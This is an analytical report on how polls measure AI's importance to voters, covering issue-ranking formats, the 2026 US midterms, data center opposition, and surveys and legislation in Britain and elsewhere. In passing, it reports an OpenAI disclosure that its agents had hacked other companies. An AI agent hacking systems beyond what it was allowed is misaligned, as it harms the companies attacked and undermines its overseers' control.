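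Both sides of the dispute over preemption, the proposal to override state AI laws, can cite polls on which level of government should regulate. Most voters would prefer one national law, but most also don't want to stop the states from acting before there is one. In early 2026, 52% of Annenberg's respondents said the federal government should take the lead, 15% said the states, and a third were unsure. The California Chamber of Commerce had found almost the same thing in 2024. But in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI, and half wanted states to act until Congress does.

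## Surveys that ask voters to rank issues

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but politicians also need to know how many would base their vote on it. Pollsters try to measure this by comparing AI with other issues, and the result depends heavily on how they set up the comparison. In September 2026, Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and 1% named technology. In a Pew survey a few weeks later, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote.

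### Five kinds of question

Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem is open-ended. For the May edition, Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,001 randomly chosen adults and sorted their replies into nearly 50 categories. Respondents may name more than one problem, and in 2026 they gave about 1.3 answers each. The format puts new issues at a disadvantage, because a subject has to be very prominent before many people mention it unprompted. Christopher Wlezien also objected that the question asks about problems, which are not the same thing as important issues.

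Other pollsters show people a list of issues and let them choose one. The list reminds people of issues they might not have thought of, which helps newer ones such as AI. But a voter whose second priority is AI counts the same as one who doesn't care about it at all.

When a survey lets people choose several issues, their second and third priorities count too. In The Center Square's October poll, 2,527 registered voters each picked three issues from a list of 21. Inflation came first with 46%, followed by the economy and jobs with 31% and health care with 28%. The national debt was near the bottom with 13%.

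In an issue battery, where people rate each issue separately, even low-priority issues score well. Before the 2018 midterms, Gallup found that roughly half of voters considered even the lowest-ranked issues, climate change and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, important to their vote. An issue's rank also depends on which answers are counted. In Gallup's September ratings (2024), education ranked sixth of 22 issues by the share of voters who called it extremely important (38%), but tied for second by the share who called it extremely or very important (85%).

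Pollsters can also show people two issues and ask which matters more to them, which keeps respondents from calling everything important. A list of 39 issues makes 741 possible pairs, far too many for one person, so each respondent sees a few pairs at random and the pollster ranks the issues by how often respondents choose them. However, the ranking doesn't show how much more one issue matters than another, and people who care about neither issue in a pair still have to pick one.

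### AI enters the lists

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which could cover anything from chatbots to social media. Between November 2025 and September 2026, that category was at 1% in December, April, August and September, and below half a percent in the other seven months. In July, fewer than six of the 1,200 adults Gallup interviewed gave an answer in that category.

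August and September were the first two consecutive months at 1%, and they followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked other companies. This might be the start of a rise, but the figures aren't precise enough to confirm one. In a sample of 1,000, the printed figure changes from less than half a percent to 1% if six people mention technology instead of four.

In July 2026, Pew asked a different open-ended question, about the single issue people most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. Economic issues came first among registered voters with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform with 9% and immigration with 7% (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). AI was not among the answers that at least 4% gave. Wlezien's objection has less force here, because voters can want to hear about an issue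 that isn't going badly, but AI did no better.

Pollsters have only recently started including AI in the lists of issues they ask voters about. Gallup's 2024 list of 22 issues included trade with other nations and transgender rights, but not AI. Some of AI's apparent rise since then therefore reflects pollsters' decision to ask about it.

But some of the rise is real. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in an early 2026 presentation, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, but found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. The presentation does not explain how the firm computed the ranking. Navigator Research, another Democratic-aligned polling project, found that the share of Americans who put AI among their most important issues rose from 7% to 21% in about a year.

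Gallup's flat line and Navigator's tripling are compatible if AI became a second or third priority for many people and the top priority for very few. Such an issue does better when people can choose several issues from a list, but it may not appear in answers to open-ended questions for a long time. It can also rise faster than any other issue and still rank 29th because it started near the bottom.

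AI also rose despite unusually strong competition from other issues. The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, and fuel prices jumped. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) shows that the share of adults who were very concerned about gasoline and energy prices rose from 43% in January to 74% in early October. In The Center Square's polls, the share of voters who chose inflation as a top-three issue rose from 37% in March to 46% in October, though the October list was slightly longer. Voters could pick only three issues, so more picks for inflation left fewer for other issues. AI would probably have ranked higher in a calmer year, even with the same level of public concern about it.

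Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion at the American Enterprise Institute for decades, told The Center Square that inflation ranks far above the national debt because people feel price increases immediately, while the debt is abstract and they don't think about it in their daily lives. The federal government spent $1.05 trillion on net interest in fiscal 2026, more than it spent on defense, but voters still put the debt near the bottom. Loss of control over AI is at least as abstract as the debt, while people notice a higher power bill right away. By Bowman's reasoning, concern about what AI costs households should rise in the rankings long before concern about catastrophe.

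### How 1%, 3% and 44% fit together

Four polls from the second half of 2026 asked about AI, or could have drawn it out, in three different formats.

| Poll | What respondents did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, July (Daniller and colleagues) | Named one issue for candidates to talk about, in their own words | Under 4% |
| Gallup, September | Named the country's most important problem, in their own words | 1% (computers and technology) |
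| NBC, October | Chose the most important issue from a list | 3% (AI data centers) |
| Pew, 28 September to 4 October | Rated 16 issues one at a time | 44% very important |

The 44% comes from *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), a report on a survey of 3,917 registered voters. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, and the economy ranked first with 84%. AI was very important to 54% of those who supported a Democratic House candidate and 34% of those who supported a Republican.

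AI faced little competition for a "very important" rating, because voters gave that rating to many issues. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73% of voters called the future of democracy very important, 68% health care, 62% education, 59% immigration and 57% foreign policy. Together with the economy, these issues add up to 403%. Four more issues ranked above AI, so each got at least AI's 44%. Adding those four and AI brings the total to at least 623%. Voters therefore called at least six issues very important on average, not counting the five that ranked below AI.

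If all those voters had to choose just one of their very important issues and chose at random, AI would get about a sixth of its 44%, or 7%. If they could choose three, AI would get about 21%, which happens to match Navigator's latest figure, though Navigator used a different list. So limiting voters to one choice explains most of the drop from 44% to NBC's 3%. The rest is probably because AI is seldom the most important of the six for people who care about it. NBC also asked about "AI data centers", so a voter worried about deepfakes or extinction might have found nothing on the list that fit.

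Concern about the economy drops much less than concern about AI when people have to choose. The economy was very important to 84% of Pew's voters, and 31% of Gallup's respondents named an economic problem unprompted. The corresponding figures for AI were 44% and about 1%. Voters' concern about the economy is both strong and widespread, while for most of them AI is one of many issues that matter.

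Gallup's survey of 1,057 registered voters, conducted from 1 to 19 October, produced much lower numbers than Pew's. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that 50% called the economy extremely important, 50% health care, 47% the war in Iran and about 40% immigration. Climate change came last of 11 issues with 29%. The difference comes mostly from the answer scales. Pew's strongest answer is "very important", but Gallup also offers "extremely important", so many people who would choose Pew's top answer would choose Gallup's second.

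UA.News's account of Gallup's list does not mention AI, but comparing the two polls gives a rough idea of where it would rank. On the economy, health care and immigration, the share who chose the top answer in Gallup's poll was 60% to 74% of the share in Pew's. Applying those ratios to Pew's figure for AI gives 26% to 32%, about the same as climate change, which is at the bottom of Gallup's list.

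Some of the 20-point gap between the parties on AI also comes from the rating format. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats gave most of Gallup's issues higher ratings than Republicans did, as they had in 2018. This tendency can't explain the whole gap, since the parties differed by only six points on the economy in Pew's survey.

In a pre-election survey by the Associated Press and NORC, 85% considered the economy an important issue, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war in Iran, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Seçimlerin kaderini ekonomi, İran savaşı ve sağlık hizmetleri belirleyecek*. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) says the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI. It also reports that 72% opposed an AI data center in their community in another poll,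 so AI could rank low as an election issue even though most people objected to local data centers.

Small differences in these rankings mean little. The economy and the cost of living were one percentage point apart in the AP-NORC survey, and EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.9 points. For the same reason, AI's 11th place in Pew's survey could easily have been 10th or 12th.

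How finely a list divides a subject can also change the ranking. NDTV's *US Midterms* reports that respondents to Emerson's September survey rated the war in Iran the most important issue, although the economy leads in most other polls. Emerson listed jobs, tariffs and gas prices as separate issues, so no single item covered the whole economy. AI regulation also ranked among the most important factors in people's vote in Emerson's survey, much higher than AI data centers ranked in NBC's poll. Rules for AI are popular and most voters dislike data centers, so neither item measures how much people care about AI in general.

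### Which result is the best guide to a vote

Voters in a congressional race usually choose between two candidates who differ on dozens of issues. AI changes a voter's choice only if it outweighs everything else they care about, or decides the vote when everything else is balanced. The survey question closest to this asks likely voters, shortly before the election, to pick one issue from a list. NBC's 3% is therefore the best of the autumn 2026 AI figures for estimating how many people might vote for a congressional candidate mainly because of AI, subject to the caveat about its wording.

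The open-ended question is too strict a test of whether an issue matters to voters, as abortion showed in 2022. In June of that year the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. According to The Center Square's *Economic issues are voters’ top priority, polling finds*, only 4% of Americans told Gallup in September that abortion was the country's most important problem, but 42% of voters said in October that it was extremely important to their vote. In November, Michigan's voters wrote abortion rights into the state constitution with 57% of the vote. In the national exit poll, about 27% chose abortion from a list of five issues as the one that mattered most to them.

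Like abortion in 2022, AI in 2026 was an issue that few people named unprompted but many rated as highly important. The comparison is limited because a court ruling had just changed abortion law for millions of people, and voters generally knew where the two parties stood on it.

The issue battery has the opposite fault, because it counts many people whose vote is not in doubt. In Pew's October survey, 44% of registered voters backed a Democrat for the House, 36% backed a Republican, and 20% were unsure or wanted someone else. Combining these shares with the ratings by party shows that, among voters who called AI very important, about 54% already supported a Democrat and 28% a Republican. The other 18%, or about 8% of all registered voters, had not settled on a major party. Feelings about President Trump also competed with AI as an influence on those votes. Kiley and colleagues found that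 63% of voters considered him a factor in their choice, with 44% thinking of their vote as one against him and 19% as one for him.

A small group can still decide a close election. If 3% of voters chose a candidate mainly because of AI and two-thirds of them favored the same one, that candidate would gain one percentage point on the opponent. Some House races are closer than that. But the real gain would be smaller, because some of those voters would have supported the same candidate anyway.

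When a local government or a referendum asks people directly about a data center, they don't have to weigh AI against inflation, so AI's low rank in national surveys matters mainly for turnout. Pew's more direct question is a better guide to these votes. Kiley and colleagues report that 61% of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, and 8% like them.

Few senior congressional aides expected AI to be a top issue for voters in the 2026 midterms. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to Americans in the elections. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and 6% chose AI and data centers (7% of Democratic aides and 5% of Republican ones). The survey recorded aides' guesses about the country's top three issues, so the 6% is not an estimate of how many voters cared about AI.

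### Is AI hidden in answers about jobs and prices?

Some people who tell a pollster they are worried about jobs or the cost of living may be thinking of AI. A worker who expects a chatbot to replace her could answer "the economy", and so could a homeowner who blames a data center for his electricity bill. If many people answer this way, the rankings understate the political importance of AI.

Blue Rose Research argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, in which an elite that has already rigged the economy uses new technology to rig it further. In its March 2026 surveys, 79% of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and 77% that AI would eliminate entire industries faster than new ones appear. In Pew's October survey, half of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, about as many as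 were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs (48%).

These results show that many people worry about both AI and the economy, but not that they mean AI when they answer "the economy". Both of those Blue Rose questions mention AI, which makes people think of it. Another pair of questions suggests that mentioning AI also inflates the worry. In the same March survey, 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, while 56% were concerned about losing one in the next year because of AI. The gap is small, but the second figure shouldn't be higher, because losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job.

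Few of the answers to Gallup's open-ended question could be worries about AI recorded as worries about jobs. In September 2026 only 1% of respondents named unemployment or jobs as the country's most important problem, so even if all of them were thinking of AI, the total for AI would be about 2%. Any further worry about AI would have to be counted in the 13% who named the cost of living or the 11% who named the economy in general.

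Most of the worry about prices has a more obvious cause than AI. In September 2026, gasoline cost 34% more than a year earlier and accounted for more than half of that month's rise in consumer prices. Concern about jobs has been rising for longer. According to Pew Research Center, the share of adults who were very concerned about people being unable to find work rose from 29% in October 2022 to 48% in October 2026, and 11 of those 19 points came before September 2024. AI may have contributed, since Americans increasingly expect it to reduce the number of jobs. A weaker job market, high interest rates and general gloom about the economy may have contributed too.

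The number of people who name another issue but have AI in mind could still be large compared with the number who name AI. If one in ten of the people who named the cost of living or the economy in the Gallup poll were thinking of AI, AI's total would rise from 1% to more than 3%. Pollsters could measure this by asking those people what they blame for the problem and counting how many mention AI.

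If some voters' worry about AI is hidden in their answers about the economy, politicians would probably respond to it with economic policy. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from job losses caused by AI, 54% chose creating good jobs, 17% direct payments and 15% no intervention. None of these options restricts AI. A candidate could win over voters who fear for their jobs by promising new factories, without mentioning testing the most powerful models. People who fear losing control of AI are also unlikely to describe that fear as a concern about the cost of living, so any worry about AI hidden in the economic answers is almost entirely about everyday harms.

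### An issue that neither party owns

In July 2026, Pew asked adults which party they agreed with on 12 policy areas. On AI, 51% agreed with neither party, 23% with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. The budget deficit was next, with 33% agreeing with neither party. On most of the other issues, that share was between 21% and 28%.

The two parties were one point apart on both AI and the economy. On the economy, 73% of adults agreed with one of the parties, and they were split about evenly between the two. Fewer than half agreed with either party on AI, so the small gap there reflects weak support for both parties' policies.

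Political scientists call a party's reputation for handling an issue "issue ownership", a term John Petrocik popularized in the 1990s. In his account, candidates try to make an election about the issues on which voters already trust their party. Republicans talk about crime, for example, and Democrats about health care. Journalists cover what the candidates talk about, so voters hear more about those issues and are more likely to have them in mind when they vote. An issue that no party owns doesn't get this attention, which is one reason AI can worry most of the public for years and remain a minor campaign subject.

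When no party owns the issue, AI also has less effect on the votes of people who already care about it. A voter who ranks AI first needs to know which candidate would do more about it. If she can't tell from party labels, she has to study the individual candidates or vote on her second issue.

Many people who answered "neither" had probably never heard what the parties' policies were, so they may not have been rejecting both. Pew finished the survey on 12 July, before OpenAI's hacking disclosure and the autumn's arguments about slowing AI down, so the share answering "neither" may have fallen by the election.

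Neither party owns AI as an issue, so either could try to claim it. Blue Rose showed people more than 1,000 political videos between January 2025 and March 2026 and measured how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI, such as a promise to guarantee a new job to anyone who loses one to AI and make the companies pay for it, did better than videos on other topics. The firm's clients are Democrats looking for a message, and its surveys didn't test the videos against an opponent's response. Still, the result suggests that Democrats could own AI as an economic issue. It is much weaker evidence about whether either party could own AI safety, since the example stresses jobs, health care and housing.

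Data centers give politicians a different reason to take up AI, because many voters in both parties dislike officials who support them. That includes 75% of Democratic voters and 44% of Republican voters, while 14% of Republicans like such officials. A candidate of either party can therefore gain by opposing a local project, particularly against an incumbent who approved it. But if both candidates oppose it, voters cannot choose between them on that issue, and it stops affecting who wins.

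## Surveys and elections outside the United States

Britons also worry about AI but do not rank it high among their priorities. In January 2026 only 5% put technology and AI among the three most important issues facing the country, though in September about seven in ten wanted more regulation of AI. It is harder to say whether this gap between concern and salience exists elsewhere, because pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries how they feel about AI but have seldom asked them to rank it against other issues.

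### Worry, wealth and trust in government

Pew asked adults in 25 countries the question it uses in its American surveys (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). A median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. The table shows ten of the countries.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust their own country to regulate AI |
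|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 37% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 65% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 57% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 72% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |

Of the 25 countries, only Israel and South Korea had more people who were mainly excited than mainly concerned. In other countries with low concern, people often had mixed feelings or no opinion. In India, about a quarter of respondents did not answer, and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI.

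People in richer countries tend to have heard more about AI, but they aren't consistently more worried about it. The correlation between a country's income per person and the share of adults who have heard a lot about AI is 0.81. Concern was below the median in Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are all rich, while 48% of people in much poorer Brazil were mainly concerned.

Worry tends to be lower where people trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between the two shares is about −0.5, or about −0.35 without India and Greece, the two extremes on trust. Australians and Canadians trust their governments on AI but still worry. The cause is also unclear. Trust in government may reduce worry, or hopeful people may both trust their government and like new technology. In Greece, 51% of those mainly excited about AI trusted their country to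 regulate it, compared with 16% of those mainly concerned. The link between worry and distrust counts against the strategists' hope that worry will become political demand, because people who doubt that their government can regulate AI have less reason to ask it to.

Ipsos' annual AI Monitor asks people in about 30 countries whether AI products and services make them nervous and, separately, whether they make them excited. On average, 52% were nervous in 2023, 50% in 2024, 53% in 2025 and 50% in 2026. In 2025, 52% were also excited, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, so at least 5% felt both. The countries surveyed changed slightly from year to year, but the flat trend resembles Pew's American results after 2023. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that reviews such surveys every year, described nervousness as growing,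 but the 2026 average doesn't support this.

The same review found that Southeast Asian countries were consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as more nervous and less excited about AI than other countries. Americans were also the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Ipsos' 2025 survey had found that excitement about AI seemed to go with optimism about the economy.

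Differences in method make the exact order of countries unreliable. Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and face to face in ten, but it surveyed Americans and Australians through standing panels, mostly online. People may admit to more worry online than to an interviewer, which might partly explain why both countries are near the top of Pew's list. But Italians and Greeks worried about as much in phone interviews, and Ipsos, which recruits mainly online, also finds the English-speaking countries unusually nervous. In poorer countries, Ipsos's online respondents are more urban, better educated and better connected than the population, so its results there probably overstate awareness and enthusiasm.

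Translation adds another source of error, because "nervous", "concerned" and "excited" don't have the same strength in every language. Survey researchers have also long found that East Asian respondents choose middle answers more often than Americans do, which may explain part of the 61% of South Koreans who said they were equally concerned and excited. A 30-point gap between two countries probably reflects a real difference in worry, but a five-point gap may not.

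### Britain's worries and priorities

Britain has the most useful polling outside the United States because several pollsters asked about both worry and priorities in 2026. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, AI products and services make 62% of Britons nervous and 29% excited. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic impact and 57% expected it to cause widespread unemployment. Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed.

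By October, 59% of Britons had an unfavorable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. As in the United States, regular AI users had much more favorable opinions than people who avoid AI. Party made less difference than it does to Americans' views of AI, which suggests that AI had not yet become a partisan issue in Britain.

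Large majorities of Britons also support regulation, though the size again depends on the question:

- 88% wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses serious risks, in a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported it in 2025.
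- 87% backed a law making developers prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% wanted to outlaw smarter-than-human AI, in a YouGov poll of January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.
- Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, in the King's College London survey.
- 69% wanted more regulation and 6% less, in an Opinium poll of September 2026 that LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* describes.

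When Opinium asked about the most powerful systems, 37% wanted a pause until stronger safeguards were in place and 18% wanted development to stop altogether. That makes 55% for at least a pause, but far fewer people chose a full stop than backed ControlAI's ban on smarter-than-human systems. None of these questions covered how likely people think extinction is. The nearest evidence is that almost one in four Britons told Opinium they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings that it could threaten humanity. People often misjudge their own habits, so this figure is better evidence of how many had noticed the warnings than of how much AI they use.

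Britons still put other issues ahead of AI. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 2,121 adults to choose up to three of the most important issues facing the country. The cost of living came first with 54% and immigration second with 47%. "Technology and AI" came 13th of 16 with 5%, and some of those people may have had other technology in mind. That share was highest among Green voters and people aged 18 to 24, at 10% each, and lowest among supporters of Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, at 1%. When asked in the same poll what the government was most focused on, 8% chose technology and AI, the same share as chose the cost of living.

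Other British rankings are similar. Ipsos's monthly *Issues Index* (2026) lists 11 issues that at least 10% of people named in February, and AI is not among them. When YouGov asked for the government's single highest priority for 2026, only 5% named the National Health Service (NHS), a leading issue in nearly every other poll, so probably very few named AI.

All three of those polls came before OpenAI's hacking disclosure in July. In September, after another round of warnings from researchers, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern. But in the October survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026), the most common answers were still the cost of living, which 90% called an important issue, the NHS (79%) and the economy (71%). Those have been the top three since the survey began asking in October 2022. AI may have risen among the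 lower-ranked issues, but measuring that would take a repeat of YouGov's January question.

### A manifesto promise without a bill

British voters could vote for AI regulation in the general election of July 2024. Labour promised in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Liberal Democrats wanted a regulatory framework covering all sectors, and the Greens wanted a precautionary approach to AI's harms. The Conservatives, then in government, stressed investment in computing power, part of it for research into safe use. Labour won a large majority, but AI was a minor subject in a campaign about living costs, the NHS and immigration.

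The new government repeated the promise that month in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament. In March 2026 a Computer Weekly opinion piece, *The upcoming King’s Speech*, complained that 20 months had passed without a bill or a consultation. According to Mediafax, ministers first planned a narrow bill that would make companies submit their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. They delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration, because they feared discouraging investment. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, then proposed a broader bill that would also cover copyright, an issue that had set musicians and other artists against the government.

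Labour had public support, a manifesto commitment and enough seats to pass almost anything, and it faced no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote requirement. But it had little reason to fear losing votes over a delay, since few voters would have noticed and fewer would have changed parties. This doesn't prove that low salience stopped the bill, because the government also faced pressure from Washington and investors. Still, a government that expected to lose seats by waiting would have had to weigh those losses against the investment.

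The summer's incidents led Parliament to take up AI again. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI able to seriously damage national security by getting around human authorities. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It was a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP proposed it without the government's backing. Such bills rarely become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Parliament's human rights committee also called for an AI bill.

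Ministers moved more slowly. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain could legislate if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. That testing depended on American cooperation. The Trump administration had for a time blocked foreign testers' access to new models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In October, Narayan announced changes to an existing cybersecurity bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

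On 1 December 2026 the government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published that day, reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham, Keir Starmer's successor, had warned of AI that could improve itself without human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement built on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. But he asked the companies to be transparent and offered to help them evaluate their models, so the British arrangements remain voluntary. Burnham was responding to what his advisers and the heads of the laboratories had told him. AI was now at the top of his agenda, though it was not the voters' top concern.

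### Germany, Japan and recent national elections

Germany and Japan each have a measure of concern about AI and a ranking of issues from close to a national election. AI was not among the leading answers in either ranking, and its exact place is unknown. In the month before Germany's federal election of February 2025, the broadcaster ARD's monthly poll found that 37% named immigration as a problem politicians most urgently needed to tackle, and 34% named the economy. With only 29% of Germans mainly concerned about AI, its absence from the leading answers is not surprising. The gap between concern and political priority is smaller in Germany than in Britain because concern is lower.

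In Japan, rising prices and the consumption tax dominated the campaign for the July 2025 upper house election. AI featured in the campaign as something to use rather than restrain. Team Mirai, a party that the AI engineer Takahiro Anno had founded that spring, campaigned for the government to make better use of digital technology. It won one seat, then 11 in the lower house election of February 2026.

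AI played a larger part in South Korea's presidential election of June 2025. The winner, Lee Jae-myung, promised to attract about 100 trillion won (roughly $70 billion) of investment in AI, and his main rival, Kim Moon-soo, promised to train 200,000 specialists. Both treated AI as an industry in which the country had to outcompete others, which fits Pew's finding that South Koreans were the least worried public it surveyed. Parliament had nevertheless passed a general AI law in December 2024, so a country can legislate on AI without much public alarm.

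Politicians have also used AI in their campaigns. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, Geert Wilders apologized to his rival Frans Timmermans for AI-made images of Timmermans that two of Wilders's MPs had spread online. Voters who disliked the images were judging the politicians, not AI policy. Dutch opposition to data centers has had a clearer effect in a local vote. In March 2022, a party that opposed a huge Meta data center won the most seats on Zeewolde's council, and Meta then halted the project.

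Other national campaigns in 2025 and 2026 may also have touched on AI. Brazil would be a better test than South Korea of whether voters act on their concern about AI, because nearly half of its adults were mainly concerned and it held a general election in October 2026. Testing this requires a survey that includes AI in its list of issues, and such surveys remain rare outside the United States and Britain.

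## How Americans voted, 2024 to 2026

When exit pollsters asked midterm voters in November 2026 how much AI and data centers had influenced their choice for Congress, 56% called the issue crucial or major. On the same day, voters in 40 of 41 local contests sided against data centers. Two years earlier, the presidential candidates had hardly mentioned AI, so its salience rose sharply. Whether AI changed who won is much less clear, because Democrats gained almost everywhere in 2026 and had many other reasons for their success.

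### From fake voices to power bills

AI played a larger part in the 2024 presidential campaign as a tool than as an issue. In January, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, and in August Donald Trump shared AI-made images suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI safety, but neither Trump nor Kamala Harris made AI a campaign theme. The national exit poll asked voters which of five issues mattered most to them, and AI was not on the list. Voters were more concerned about prices and jobs. ABC News reported that about two-thirds of voters in the exit poll thought the economy was in bad shape, and 47% said their own finances were worse than four years earlier.

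Some local officials had already lost their seats over data centers. In June 2023, the chair of the county board in Prince William County, Virginia, lost a Democratic primary after supporting a huge data center project beside a Civil War battlefield.

Data centers became an issue in state elections in November 2025, mostly because of electricity bills. In Georgia, an elected commission decides how much the utility Georgia Power may charge. The utility's bills had risen six times in two years, to an average of $175 a month, and it wanted to spend $15 billion on new generating capacity, mainly for data centers, according to AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). Two Democrats defeated Republican members of the commission. Electricity costs were also a key issue in the races for governor in New Jersey and Virginia, both of which Democrats won.

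About six in ten New Jersey voters told exit pollsters that their utility bills were a major problem, according to WHYY's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025). But Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll could yet show whether people had voted with data centers in mind.

The New Jersey result was a warning to Democrats who hoped to win on electricity. The Republican candidate, Jack Ciattarelli, won the voters who called electricity a major problem, according to CBS News (2025), even though Mikie Sherrill, the Democrat who beat him, had promised to freeze rates. Democrats had held New Jersey's governorship for eight years, while Republicans held every seat on Georgia's commission. In both states, people angry about their bills seem to have turned against whoever was in charge. Two states are too few to establish a pattern, but in 2026 Republicans held the White House,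 Congress and the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, so the same anger could have helped Democrats even if few voters knew what either party would do about AI.

### What midterm voters told exit pollsters

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. They also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three data center hot spots, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

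The polling firm SSRS ran the exit polls for a consortium that included the major television networks and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. The AP publishes its share as the AP Voter Poll. Similar numbers from NBC, CNN, CBS and the AP are therefore not independent confirmation of one another.

| Pollster | What voters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
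| SSRS | Rated AI and data centers as a factor in their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| SSRS | Rated the cost of living and, separately, corruption in the same way | About 90% crucial or major for each |
| SSRS | Chose the most important of six issues | Economy 39%, democracy 32%, AI not offered |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | Gave the issue that drove their vote | AI 1%, in last place |

In the first two rows, AI mattered to a majority of voters, but to far fewer than prices or corruption did. As in other polls that ask about each issue separately, voters could call all three crucial, and many must have done so.

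News outlets described the poll question on AI differently. Nazzaro and Frazin wrote in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's poll called data centers crucial. *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), an AP story published by Boston 25 News, reported that about a quarter said the same of AI. The 23% could therefore include both people worried about the technology, such as its effect on their jobs, and people worried about the buildings, such as their effect on well water.

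The exit poll question about the most important issue can't show how AI ranked. Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, a Romanian report of NBC's early figures, lists six options: the economy, democracy, immigration, health care, foreign policy and climate. Their shares add up to 100%, so a voter whose main concern was AI had to pick something else. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) gives almost the same result, with about four in ten choosing the economy and three in ten democracy.

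Very few people voted because of AI, according to Cygnal's post-election poll. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, as saying in a Newsweek webinar that "AI was literally the bottom option at one percent". That is close to the 3% in NBC's October poll. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after winning, many voters named AI companies and data centers, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

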